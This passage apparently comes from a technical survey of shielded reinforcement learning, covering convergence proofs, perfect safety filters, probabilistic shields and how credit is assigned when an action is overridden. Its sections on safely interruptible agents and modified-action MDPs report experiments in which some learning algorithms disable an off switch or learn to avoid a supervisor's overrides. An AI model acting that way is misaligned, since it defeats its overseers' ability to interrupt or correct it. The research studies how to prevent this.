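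A single change to the shield doesn't prevent convergence, because infinitely many visits still follow it. But the shrinking step sizes that guarantee convergence also make the agent slow to adapt. If the shield never stops changing, there is no fixed MDP whose values the estimates can converge to.

Brorholt and colleagues observed the effect of changing a shield during training, using shields that learn from the agent's data. Before there is any data, nearly every action seems unsafe, so the shield mostly allows only actions close to the safest one available. After the shield's first update, at 1,000 episodes, the average reward dropped in three of five tasks before recovering. They explain that the agent "effectively experiences a different environment" after the update.

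In the ant task, agents whose shields updated every 250 or 500 episodes ended with average rewards of about −10.7 and −10.5. With updates every 1,000 episodes or more, the averages were between 5.3 and 6.2. The changing MDP may not be the only reason for the lower rewards, since frequent early updates also rely on less data. In the crossroads task, where the agent chooses between a safe road and a riskier one with higher rewards, the update interval made no difference.

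Counting the shield's data as part of its memory does not make the product argument work if that data includes transition counts. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a shield that starts with loose bounds on unknown environment parameters and is conservative until it can tighten them. An agent could in principle observe such bounds, or the transition counts that Brorholt and colleagues use. But the counts only increase, so the same combined state never occurs twice, and the agent cannot visit any state-action pair infinitely often.

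Goodall and Belardinelli prove convergence for a changing shield under the weaker condition that it eventually stops making mistakes. Their agent learns a backup policy to minimize the probability of breaking the safety rule. The shield allows a proposed action if taking it and then following the backup policy keeps that probability low enough. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action, and the algorithm updates the rejected action's value toward zero, the lowest possible value because rewards in their setting are never negative. Once the shield classifies every action correctly, the update rule no longer changes, and the estimates converge to the best values achievable with the allowed actions.

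It is difficult to ensure that the shield becomes correct. The proof assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, because the estimates of risk have to converge too. But the agent never executes the actions the shield rejects, so a mistaken rejection can go uncorrected, as with the shields of Brorholt and colleagues. Their solution of sometimes exploring without the shield would let the agent try those actions. Even with unlimited data, the shield might never settle on whether to allow an action whose true risk is exactly at the limit.

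Goodall and Belardinelli also consider a shield that never stops making mistakes. If it misclassifies actions with probability δ and no reward exceeds R, their bound on the final error of any estimate is

δR / (1 − γ)²

With δ at 1%, R at 1 and γ at 0.9, the error is at most 1, while the highest possible return is 10. With γ at 0.99, the bound rises to 100, which is also the highest possible return, so the bound is uninformative. An agent that plans far ahead therefore needs a much more reliable shield for this guarantee to be useful.

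### No rate, and no guarantee for neural networks

Alshiekh and colleagues show that the estimates eventually converge, but not how quickly. A convergence rate would bound the error after a given number of steps, and a regret bound would limit how much less total reward an agent collects while learning than one that acts optimally from the start. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published bound of either kind specific to shielded learners.

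If the shield is fixed and the agent can see the shield's memory, the product is an ordinary MDP, so existing bounds for Q-learning apply to it. These bounds generally get worse as the number of states grows, and the tank's shield multiplies that number by about six. They could therefore suggest that the shield slows learning, even though Q-learning on the tank found the optimal policy considerably sooner with a shield. A useful bound would have to account for how the shield changes which states the agent visits.

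Some recent results do include numbers, but for the shield's accuracy and not for the agent's progress. Goodall and Belardinelli calculate how often the agent must visit each pair before a shield based on estimated probabilities is reliable. The number is proportional to

(H/ε)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ)

where H is how many steps ahead the shield looks, ε is the allowed error in its estimate of the risk, δ is the probability of failure, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For 100 states, 10 steps and an error of 0.01, this comes to about 100 million visits to every pair, even before the logarithm. It is a worst-case figure, and the shield may become accurate much sooner. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a different kind of bound, on how closely a shielded policy can match any given safe policy when the shield's risk estimates are slightly off.

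The product argument establishes even less for neural networks. A shielded algorithm inherits convergence only if the algorithm converges without a shield, and deep Q-learning is not guaranteed to do so in general. Updating a table changes one entry at a time, but updating a network for one state also changes its estimates for others, so errors no longer have to shrink by a factor of γ. Alshiekh and colleagues describe shielding as compatible with such approximations, but this means only that the two can run together, not that learning will converge.

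Guarantees for learned shields depend on how accurate the learned part is. *ProSh* (2025) builds its shield from a learned estimate of future costs, and its bounds include the largest error in that estimate over all states and actions. This error can shrink to zero when the estimate is stored in a table and there are enough visits, but it is usually impossible to check when the estimate comes from a neural network.

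Goodall and Belardinelli similarly extend their results to neural networks only by assuming that the learned model of the environment is accurate enough. They tested this version on two safety rules in *Seaquest* and on three simulated driving tasks, with images as input. In all five tests, the shielded agent broke the rules less often than an unshielded agent with the same kind of model, but it never stopped entirely.

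## Whether the limit is the best safe policy

An agent that converges behind a shield has found the best policy for the filtered MDP, but that policy may still be poor. On the ledge, Q-learning converges to a policy worth 2.7 behind a shield that blocks only dashing, and to one worth 2 behind a shield that also blocks walking. The important comparison is with the best policy that is safe in the original environment. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that the agent's policy is as good as that one if the shield blocks only what it has to.

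### The safety-critical MDP and the perfect filter

Oh and colleagues take an ordinary MDP and add a failure set F, which contains every state that must never occur. They call the result a safety-critical MDP. The agent has to maximize its expected return under the condition that

Pr(sₜ is outside F at every step t) = 1

This is stricter than the usual formulation, which defines a separate safety cost and limits only its average. An agent can keep that average low and still crash once in a thousand runs.

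To stay out of F, the agent has to avoid some states that are not failures themselves. If the water tank's valve has just opened at 95 liters, nothing has gone wrong yet, but the level may pass 100 before the valve can close.

A set of states is controlled-invariant if some policy can keep the system inside it forever. The maximal controlled-invariant safe set, written Ω*, is the largest such set that contains no failures. It leaves out every state from which no policy can rule out a failure, such as the one where the valve has just opened at 95 liters. An action is safe in a state s if every state it could lead to is in Ω*, and A_safe(s) is the set of these actions.

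A filter φ takes a state and a proposed action and returns the action to execute. It is perfect if it meets two conditions in every state of Ω*:

1. φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s), whatever the proposal a.
2. φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A_safe(s).

A perfect filter is a post-posed shield that is as permissive as it can be while staying safe. Any safe action can replace an unsafe one, so both a fixed fallback and projection can qualify. The original shield on the ledge is perfect, but the one that also blocks walking violates condition 2.

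### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that every training episode starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment's rules don't change over time. It also assumes that a perfect filter exists and stays fixed. It has three parts:

1. **Safe learning.** The system stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever the agent proposes.
2. **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered MDP.
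3. **Optimality.** If a policy's value in the filtered MDP is within ε of the best possible, then the same policy, executed through the same filter, is safe and within ε of the best safe policy in the original MDP.

Part 2 is close to the product argument for Q-learning and has the same limits. Part 3 doesn't depend on how the agent found its policy, so it also applies to a neural network that happens to reach a near-optimal policy.

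Part 3 holds because the filter executes only safe actions, so every filtered policy behaves like some safe policy and can't have a higher value than the best safe policy. The filter also leaves safe policies unchanged, so the best safe policy is available in the filtered MDP and has the same value there as in the original MDP. The optimal value in the filtered MDP therefore equals the value of the best safe policy in the original.

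The formal proof compares two equations. The best values in the filtered MDP satisfy

V(s) = max [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ], over all proposals a

where E V(s′) is the expected value of the next state after the filter has executed φ(s, a). The best safe values in the original MDP satisfy

V(s) = max [ r(s, b) + γ E V(s′) ], over the actions b in A_safe(s)

Condition 1 ensures that φ(s, a) is always in A_safe(s), and condition 2 ensures that every action in A_safe(s) is φ(s, a) for some proposal a. The two maxima are therefore over the same actions. Since γ is below 1, an equation of this kind has only one bounded solution, so the best values are the same.

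Some policies are only close to optimal. Suppose a policy on the ledge proposes careful 70% of the time in B and dash 30%. The shield makes it execute careful every time. Its value in the filtered MDP equals the executed policy's value in the original MDP, so any shortfall from the best value also carries over unchanged.

The theorem's benchmark is the best safe policy, which can be much worse than the best policy overall. If dash earned 10 instead of −10 and were still unsafe, walking and dashing would be worth 9, while the best safe policy would still be worth 2.7. The safety rule causes this loss of 6.3, and any other method that prevented dashing would cause the same loss.

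### Experiments with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the theory in Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots with safety rules. They trained a small car on two tasks. In Goal, it had to reach a fixed target while avoiding four pillars and staying inside a square wall. It earned reward for getting closer, plus a bonus for arriving. In Circle, it earned reward for driving fast along the edge of a circle, and the only safety rule was to stay inside the wall.

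Standard numerical methods for computing Ω* don't scale beyond about six state dimensions, and the car's observations have 72 dimensions in Goal and 40 in Circle. Oh and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy that tries to avoid failure, together with a function that estimates how safe a situation is. They built two filters from these:

- The value-based filter executes the proposal if the learned function rates it as safe, and the fallback action otherwise.
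- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposal followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It allows the proposal only if the car can safely come to a stop, since a stationary car can't hit anything.

The car used soft actor-critic (SAC) to learn with each filter. The two comparisons were SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which is designed to keep the expected safety cost within a budget. Every method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

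| Method | Violations in training | Final return in Goal | Final return in Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based filter | none | about equal to SAC | highest |
| SAC, value-based filter | fewer than SAC or CPO | about equal to SAC | about equal to SAC |
| SAC, no filter | second most in Goal, most in Circle | – | – |
| CPO | most in Goal, second most in Circle | about equal to SAC, after extra training | about equal to SAC, after extra training |

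The rollout-based filter also sped up learning considerably in Circle, but less in Goal. Oh and colleagues suggest that the layout of the tasks explains this. In Circle, the car earns more by going faster, and a fast car that is still learning often runs into the wall. The filter prevents those crashes, so more of the car's experience comes from useful driving. In Goal, the shortest route often misses every obstacle anyway, so the filter has fewer collisions to prevent.

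These results fit the theorem but don't confirm it directly. Nobody knows the best safe return for either task, so equal returns show only that the filtered agents did as well as the alternatives. The rollout-based filter also isn't perfect, because it blocks a proposal whenever the fallback policy couldn't stop the car in time, even if another maneuver would have been safe. Yet in Circle, the car earned its highest return with this filter. An unfiltered car can drive in every way a filtered one can, so SAC without a filter must have settled on a suboptimal policy. The advantage in Circle therefore came from better learning, which the theorem doesn't cover.

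The filters also needed a lot of training. The safety policy trained for 2 million steps, 20 times as many as were allotted for Goal, and the violation counts don't include this stage. A designer can avoid repeating this training by reusing a filter for other tasks, as long as the environment and the failure set stay the same.

### When some risk is acceptable

A failure probability of exactly zero is hard to achieve in a random environment. If wind could push a drone any distance, however improbably, Ω* would be empty and the theorem would not apply. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shield that allows no risk may block most actions, because each has some tiny chance of leading to failure.

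Allowing a small risk can make it impossible for a shield to be both safe and fully permissive. Heck and colleagues confirm that a shield can be both when the risk limit is zero. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, they give a five-state MDP in which no shield can be both.

In the example, the agent may fail at most 50% of the time. A coin flip sends it left or right, and on either side it can take a safe action or a risky one that always ends in failure. A policy that takes the risky action on only one side fails half the time, which is within the limit, while a policy that takes it on both sides always fails. Suppose the agent lands on the left and proposes the risky action. The shield can't observe what the agent would have done on the right. If it allows the risky action on both sides, it permits the policy that always fails, but if it blocks the action on either side, it interferes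 with a safe policy that takes the risk only there.

A shield can stay safe here by allowing the risky action on only one side, but that may be the side with the lower reward. Suppose the risky action earns 5 on the left and 8 on the right before the failure, while the safe actions earn nothing. Without discounting, the best safe policy takes the risk on the right and earns 4 on average. An agent whose shield allows the risk only on the left can earn at most 2.5 on average.

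*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by letting the agent distribute the risk. As part of each action, the agent sets a risk limit for every possible next state, and the average of these limits must stay within its current limit. Before the coin flip, it could choose 0% for the left and 100% for the right, which averages to 50% and lets it earn the full 4. If the shield uses the exact lowest achievable risk in every state, the best policy it allows is also the best safe policy. If it uses upper estimates instead, the return approaches the best safe return as the estimates get tighter, provided that some policy is strictly safer than the limit requires.

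Even a shield that preserves the optimum can slow learning. In two grid worlds from the same paper, the direct route to the goal is too close to lava. Unshielded PPO learned that route almost immediately. Shielded PPO eventually earned nearly the full reward, but it took much longer because it had to find a safe detour.

### What a conservative shield can cost

Designers often adjust how conservative a shield is with a single parameter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) uses a number δ that ranges from 0, where the shield blocks nothing, to 1, where it allows only the safest actions. In Heck and colleagues' version, a δ of 0.5 allows an action if its risk is at most twice the lowest achievable risk, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterward. The 2018 paper warns that the shield may restrict the agent too much.

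A short calculation shows how much return an agent can lose under a conservative shield. Let V*(s) be the value of state s under the best safe policy, and let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in s and following that policy afterward. If the shield removes the best action, the agent must take the best remaining one, and the one-step loss is V*(s) minus the highest Q*(s, a) among the allowed actions. Let d be the largest such loss in any state.

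Suppose the agent always takes the allowed action with the highest Q*. Then at each step

V*(s) ≤ d + r + γ E V*(s′)

The same inequality holds for the next state, and for the one after that. Substituting each into the one before gives

V*(s) ≤ (expected return of this agent) + d(1 + γ + γ² + …)

The sum in parentheses is 1/(1 − γ). The best policy behind the shield does at least as well as this agent, so the shield costs at most

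d / (1 − γ)

When d is 0.1, the loss is at most 1 if γ is 0.9, but it could be as high as 10 if γ is 0.99.

On the long ledge, the loss can be this large. Suppose the last forward step earns 10, γ is 0.9, and a conservative shield forbids that step. The agent can still wait. If it could step forward afterward, waiting once would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so d is 1. But the shield forbids the forward step every time, so the agent never collects the reward and loses the full 10, which is exactly 1/(1 − 0.9).

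The loss is usually smaller than the general bound. If the shield removes the best action at most k times in an episode, the loss is at most kd. On the original ledge, a shield that forbids walking removes the best action once, and d is 0.7. The loss there is 0.7, compared with a general bound of 7.

The number of blocked actions is a poor measure of the loss. A shield could block hundreds of safe actions without causing any loss if it leaves one of the best actions available in every state. Before training, a designer rarely knows V* well enough to calculate d, so the bound is more useful for understanding a loss than for predicting one. The bound also assumes that the shield may block safe actions but never allows unsafe ones. A learned filter, such as the value-based one for the car, can make both mistakes.

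### The case that filtering limits performance

Oh and colleagues cite four earlier works for the view that enforcing safety during training hinders learning or limits the final policy. One of them, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020), shows that action projection can make Q-learning settle on a policy worse than the best safe one.

They argue that because a shielded agent executes only safe actions, learning from those actions may give it Q-values that are accurate for them and wrong for all others. In the steering example, where the safe commands lie between −0.4 and 0.4, suppose the best safe command is −0.2, with a value of 5, while 0.4 has a value of 3. The agent has never executed 0.9, but its network extrapolates a value of 6 for it, so the agent proposes 0.9. Projection changes this to 0.4, and the agent gets 3 instead of 5.

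Gros and colleagues recommend searching only the safe commands for the highest Q-value, which gives −0.2. They say the loss from projection depends on the problem, and they don't investigate how large it is.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the Q-values in the two arguments are different. In the filtered MDP, the agent learns the results of its proposals, including the filter's effect. It proposes 0.9, gets the result of action 0.4, and learns that proposing 0.9 is worth 3. Once it has tried enough proposals, it prefers −0.2. In the case Gros and colleagues describe, the agent picks its proposal as if the projection did not exist.

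*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), by Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, including Gros, supports this reading. They prove that the best achievable value is the same whether the projection is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. They also caution that this result is of limited practical use for continuous tasks, where algorithms rarely find an optimal policy. Projection can make finding one harder, because it maps many different unsafe actions to the same safe action and so gives a gradient-based algorithm little information about how to improve.

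A filter can also reduce performance if the designer adds it only after training. Suppose leaving the ledge earns 4, and dash earns 10 but is still unsafe. An agent that trains without a shield learns to walk to B and dash, which is worth 9. If the designer then attaches the shield, the agent still walks to B, but the shield replaces dash with careful and the return is 2.7. An agent that trained behind the shield would have learned to leave the ledge and earn 4. Oh and colleagues mention a similar problem in robotics, where a policy that doesn't take the filter into account may keep attempting unsafe actions and swing back and forth as the filter corrects it. Their theorem doesn't cover such policies, since they are not optimal in the filtered MDP.

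Other disagreements arise because papers compare the constrained agent with different sets of policies. *Safety through Permissibility* (2024) objects that constraining the agent changes the optimal policy and gives no guarantee of convergence in the original problem. This is true if the original problem allows unsafe policies. Oh and colleagues exclude those policies from the start, so a filter that blocks them does not reduce performance by their measure.

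### Why the filter has to stay the same

On the ledge, a policy that walks to B and always proposes dash is as optimal in the filtered MDP as one that proposes careful. The theorem applies to both only if the designer deploys them with the filter used in training.

Even replacing that filter with another perfect one can break the guarantee. Suppose B has a third action, crawl, which is safe and earns 1. A filter can then replace dash with either careful or crawl and still be perfect. If the agent trains with the careful filter and the designer deploys it with the crawl filter, a policy that walks and proposes dash is still safe, but its return falls from 2.7 to 0.9, which is less than the 2 it would earn by leaving at once. A policy that proposes careful earns 2.7 with either filter.

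## Which action gets the credit in value-based learning

On the ledge, a policy that walks to B and proposes dash earns as much behind the shield as one that walks there and proposes careful. Which policy the agent learns depends partly on whether its algorithm credits the proposed action or the executed one by putting it in the learning tuple. This choice also determines which decision problem the agent solves.

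### Two problems from the same overrides

Most of the difference is not visible in the original ledge example, because dashing there is unprofitable as well as unsafe. Suppose that dash earns 10 but is still unsafe, and that B has a third action, halt, which earns 0 and ends the episode. A human supervisor replaces the shield and changes a proposed dash to halt nine times out of ten. Otherwise, the dash goes ahead.

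If Q-learning credits the proposed action, its estimate for dash is 1, the average of one return of 10 and nine of 0. Being careful is worth 3, so walking is worth 2.7, and the agent learns to walk and be careful. This policy solves the filtered MDP, in which the supervisor is part of the environment.

If Q-learning credits the executed action, dashes that the supervisor stopped count as halts, so every dash in its data earned 10. Its estimates approach 10 for dash and 9 for walking. The agent learns to walk and propose dash, which returns only 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, less than the 2 for leaving. Its estimates are still correct for the original MDP, where nobody intervenes and a dash earns 10.

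While the supervisor is present, the agent gets more reward if it credits the actions it proposes. But a designer may not want the agent to adapt to the supervisor at all.

### Safely interruptible agents

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for algorithms that learn as if nobody would ever interrupt them again. Their example is a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If the robot learns from these interruptions as part of its task, it has more reason to stay indoors. In a worse case, an agent might learn to disable the button that stops it.

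Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy and not as an event in the environment. If π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the policy it has to follow during an interruption, the executed action comes from

INT(π)(a | s) = θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

Here I(s) is a number from 0 to 1 that specifies how often to interrupt in state s, and θ limits the probability of interruption. An algorithm is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, π approaches a policy that would be optimal without them.

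Orseau and Armstrong keep the limit θ below 1 during training because an agent that is always interrupted in a certain state can never try its own actions there. They let θ approach 1 over time. In one of their schedules, the agent explores with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state, and θ is 1 − 1/√n. If m actions are available, the agent executes each with a probability of at least 1/(mn). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the agent executes every action infinitely often. By the 10,000th visit, the operator can interrupt 99% of the time.

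Under these conditions, Q-learning is safely interruptible, but SARSA is not. The proof for SARSA is a counterexample with two states and a γ of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay and earn 0.9 or move on and earn 1. In the second, it earns 1 again unless an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, moving on is better, because earning 1 at every step is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions happen at least half the time, moving on is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75. SARSA uses the executed action in its target, so it learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it.

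Safe SARSA fixes this with a small change. Its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption forces a different one. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker, long-run average version of safe interruptibility for an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. They think agents should still take some interruptions into account. For example, a robot with a scheduled shutdown at 2 a.m. each night should prepare for it.

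### The modified-action MDP

Langlois and Everitt extend the analysis to overrides of any kind in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021). Their modified-action MDP adds a function, P_A(a | π, s), to an ordinary MDP. This function gives the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call π the virtual policy and the resulting distribution of executed actions the empirical policy.

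Both kinds of shield fit this description. If a post-posed shield executes b with probability ρ(b | s, a) when the agent proposes a, then

P_A(b | π, s) = Σ π(a | s) ρ(b | s, a), summed over the proposals a

The function can also depend on the policy as a whole. For example, a supervisor might inspect the inner workings of a policy network and let the agent act only if they look acceptable. A filtered MDP can't represent this, because its override depends only on the state and the proposal.

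In an ordinary MDP, several learning objectives lead to the same optimal policies. Langlois and Everitt show that these objectives can lead to different policies when someone modifies the agent's actions.

The most direct objective is reward maximization:

π = arg max E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | π]

Evolution strategies try many slight variations of a policy, measure the return of each, and move toward the ones that did best. The measured returns include the effects of all overrides, so a policy maximizes the measured return exactly when it is optimal in the modified-action MDP. With the supervisor on the ledge, that policy is to walk and be careful, for a return of 2.7. Langlois and Everitt give no convergence theorem for evolution strategies, and they note that the version they tested can get stuck in a local optimum.

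Q-learning is based on a different objective, Bellman optimality:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E max Q(s′, a′), over all actions a′

π(s) = the action with the highest Q(s, a)

In these equations, a is the executed action. P_A doesn't appear in them, so their solution is the best policy for the original MDP, whatever the supervisor does. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to this solution if it credits the executed action and the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often.

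SARSA replaces the maximum with the value of the next action. When overrides are possible, "the next action" has two meanings, which lead to two objectives. The virtual policy value uses the agent's own policy:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from π(s′)

The empirical policy value uses the action that the environment receives:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from P_A(π, s′)

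In both cases, π again picks the action with the highest Q-value.

Virtual SARSA uses the same target as Safe SARSA and converges to the same values as Q-learning if exploration fades out over time. Empirical SARSA also needs exploration to fade out, and it converges only if its equations have a solution. With the supervisor on the ledge, Empirical SARSA assigns dash a value of 10 and careful a value of 3. But after the agent proposes dash, the next executed action is usually halt, so B is worth 1 and walking is worth 0.9. The agent therefore learns to leave, but it still proposes dash if exploration takes it to B.

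| Objective | Algorithm | Convergence result | Policy with the supervisor | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | Evolution strategies | None | Walk, propose careful | 2.7 |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | To the best values of the original MDP | Walk, propose dash | 0.9 |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual SARSA | To the best values of the original MDP | Walk, propose dash | 0.9 |
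| Empirical policy value | Empirical SARSA | Only if a solution exists | Leave | 2 |

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a policy can avoid overrides. It can steer toward states where overrides are less restrictive, as empirical SARSA does by leaving. It can also choose a current action that does not trigger an override, as the reward-maximizing policy does by proposing the action *careful*. Reward maximization gives an agent a reason to do both. The empirical policy value gives it a reason to do only the first, and the other two objectives give it no reason to do either.

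An agent that ignores overrides usually does worse while the overrides continue. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which reanalyzes the model with causal graphs, states that ignoring the override mechanism is suboptimal in general. With the supervisor on the ledge, an agent that ignores overrides loses 2.7 − 0.9 = 1.8 per episode.

### When the empirical objective has no solution

Langlois and Everitt prove that the empirical objective can be impossible to satisfy. Their example has one state, three actions and a discount factor γ of 0.9. The first action gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, the second gives −2 and ends it, and the third gives 1 and leaves the agent in the same state. The supervisor intervenes only if the policy picks the third action with probability 1, in which case it substitutes the second.

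If the policy always picks the first action, the third action is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. That is more than 2, so the policy should switch to the third action. If it does, the supervisor forces the second action from then on, so the third is worth only 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8. The first action is now better, so the policy should switch back.

Mixing the two actions doesn't help. As long as the policy picks the third action with a probability below 1, the supervisor does nothing and that action is worth at least 2.8, so the policy should always pick it. But always picking it triggers the supervisor.

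This example requires a supervisor who reads the policy's probabilities and reacts only when one of them reaches exactly 1. A shield that checks each proposed action has no such threshold, so the example may not matter much for ordinary shields. But it shows that empirical SARSA isn't guaranteed to converge in every modified-action MDP.

### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on two small grid worlds, adapted from a 2017 set by Leike and colleagues. In one, the agent has to reach a goal but may need to pass through a cell where a supervisor can stop it permanently. It can prevent this by first going to a button that disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky is on the way to the goal. Moving over the bottle earns a small reward, but afterward a random action replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time, usually taking it away from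 the goal.

A designer would want the agent to leave the off switch alone and avoid the whisky, but no algorithm did both. Q-learning and virtual SARSA left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical SARSA and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Some runs of virtual SARSA fluctuated between strategies in the off-switch task, probably because the step size was fixed.

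Leike and colleagues saw the same difference between Q-learning and SARSA and suggested that it arose because Q-learning is off-policy and SARSA is on-policy. Virtual SARSA contradicts this explanation, because it is on-policy and still ignores overrides. The difference depends on which next action the algorithm uses in its target.

The designer can get both behaviors by choosing the learning tuple separately for each kind of override. If the algorithm records the proposed action after the agent drinks the whisky, the random actions become part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the bottle. When the supervisor stops the agent, the algorithm can record the executed action instead, and the agent still ignores the off switch. This works only if the override depends on nothing but the policy's choice in the current state.

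A third experiment, with a supervisor who tested policies in simulation, also showed that the algorithms differ in whether they adapt to oversight.

These agents had no memory, and an override can affect an agent with memory in another way. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, extend the modified-action MDP to drones that can't observe everything around them. The drone's policy keeps a running summary of past observations, and during an override, maneuvers the policy did not choose change this summary. In simulation, the drones had a higher risk of collision after they regained control. The best of three designs that gave the policy information about the interruption reduced these collisions by 74%. So the agent may need information about an override even if the learning tuple contains the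 right action.

### When the agent never executes the blocked action

A supervisor who misses one dash in ten gives the agent the data that the convergence theorems require, but a reliable shield doesn't, because it interrupts every dash. Orseau and Armstrong rule out this case, in which the probability of interruption is 1. More exploration doesn't help, because the shield overrides exploratory dashes too.

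On the original ledge, suppose that all estimates start at 5 and a post-posed shield replaces dash with careful. If the algorithm credits the proposed action, dash gets its own updates and its estimate falls to 3. If the algorithm credits the executed action, as Könighofer and colleagues advise, only careful gets updates. The estimate for dash stays at 5, and what happens to the estimate for walking depends on the target:

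| Algorithm | Dash | Careful | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, credit to the proposed action | 3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Q-learning, credit to the executed action | 5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Virtual SARSA | 5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Empirical SARSA | 5 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Q-learning, credit to the executed action, maximum over allowed actions | 5 | 3 | 2.7 |

The SARSA values apply once exploration has faded out. Empirical SARSA gives walking the correct value because the next executed action is always the careful one. Q-learning and virtual SARSA overrate walking because their targets include the estimate for dash, the same error as with a preemptive shield. Here the agent also keeps proposing dash, because its estimate of 5 is higher than the 3 for careful, and the shield has to override it on every visit to B.

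On the long ledge, the same error can stop the agent from reaching the goal. Suppose the last forward step gives a reward of 10, all estimates start at 5, and the shield replaces stepping off with waiting. If the agent credits the executed action, its estimate for stepping off stays at 5 in every cell. The true value of moving forward is 3.87 in the first cell, 4.30 in the second and 4.78 in the third. These are all below 5, so the agent prefers to step off in these cells, and the shield makes it wait. Only exploration can get it past them. If the designer turns exploration off after training, the agent waits in the first cell forever.

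### Restricting the maximum

As with a preemptive shield, the fix is to take the maximum only over allowed actions. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) uses this restricted update with both a table and a neural network. The estimate for dash stays at 5, so the agent must also choose only among allowed actions when it acts. Otherwise it would value walking correctly but still propose dash in B.

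Restricting the agent's choice of action isn't enough if the maximum in the value update still includes unsafe actions, for the same reason that adding a filter after training can reduce performance. In an example from Kalweit and colleagues, an agent trained this way heads for an unsafe return of 3 and ends up with a safe return of 1. A different choice earlier would have led to a safe return of 2, and the agent makes that choice when the maximum is restricted too.

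In a task with one tempting but unsafe branch, the restricted update found the best safe policy with 25% fewer samples than ordinary Q-learning that received a reward of minus infinity for entering an unsafe state. With ten such branches, it needed up to 90% fewer. The penalized agent had to learn separately that each branch was bad, while the restricted one never considered them.

The restriction requires more information from the shield. Deep Q-learning trains on random batches of past tuples, and each update requires the set of actions allowed in the tuple's next state. Kalweit and colleagues recompute these sets for every batch. If the shield is slow, it may be better to store each set in its tuple.

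### When the difference in value is small

Crediting the proposed action ensures that its value gets updated, but it may leave the agent with little reason to prefer safe actions. *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Seurin, Preux and Pietquin, 2019) studies environments that reject a forbidden action, leaving the agent in the same state with a reward of 0. The value of the forbidden action is therefore γ times the value of the best action in that state. With a γ of 0.99, the two values differ by only 1%, and a neural network needs a lot of data to tell them apart.

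One test used a maze with five types of room and 15 actions, only three of which were valid in any given room. Ordinary deep Q-learning reached the exit 20% of the time. It usually learned how to act in one type of room and kept proposing invalid actions in the others. In a text-based game with 46 possible commands, ordinary deep Q-learning succeeded about half the time.

Seurin and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pushes the values of forbidden actions below those of valid ones by a margin of 0.1. The agent then proposed fewer forbidden actions and learned near-optimal policies faster. The added term requires a signal that the environment rejected the action, and a second network that predicts which actions are valid.

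Another way to update blocked actions is through the reward. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an "informed shield" sends a negative reward for each blocked action.

### Untried actions in deep learning

When a neural network estimates action values, its estimate for a blocked action shifts as it trains on other actions, but no data on the blocked action ever corrects that estimate.

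Researchers know this problem from offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) named it extrapolation error. It arises when the target uses a next action that is rare or missing in the data for that state. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) notes that reweighting the examples can't fix this, because there are no examples of the missing action.

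Taking the maximum makes the errors worse, since it favors whichever action the network overestimates most. Suppose ten blocked actions all have a true value of 0, and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.5. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how such an error then spreads backward through the targets of earlier states.

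The errors can also reinforce themselves. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) points out that when a network raises its estimates for familiar actions, it may raise those for similar, untried actions too. Suppose waiting earns nothing and leaves the agent in the same state, and the network always rates a blocked action 1 higher than waiting. If the blocked action has the highest estimate, the value w of waiting approaches the solution of

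w = 0.9(w + 1)

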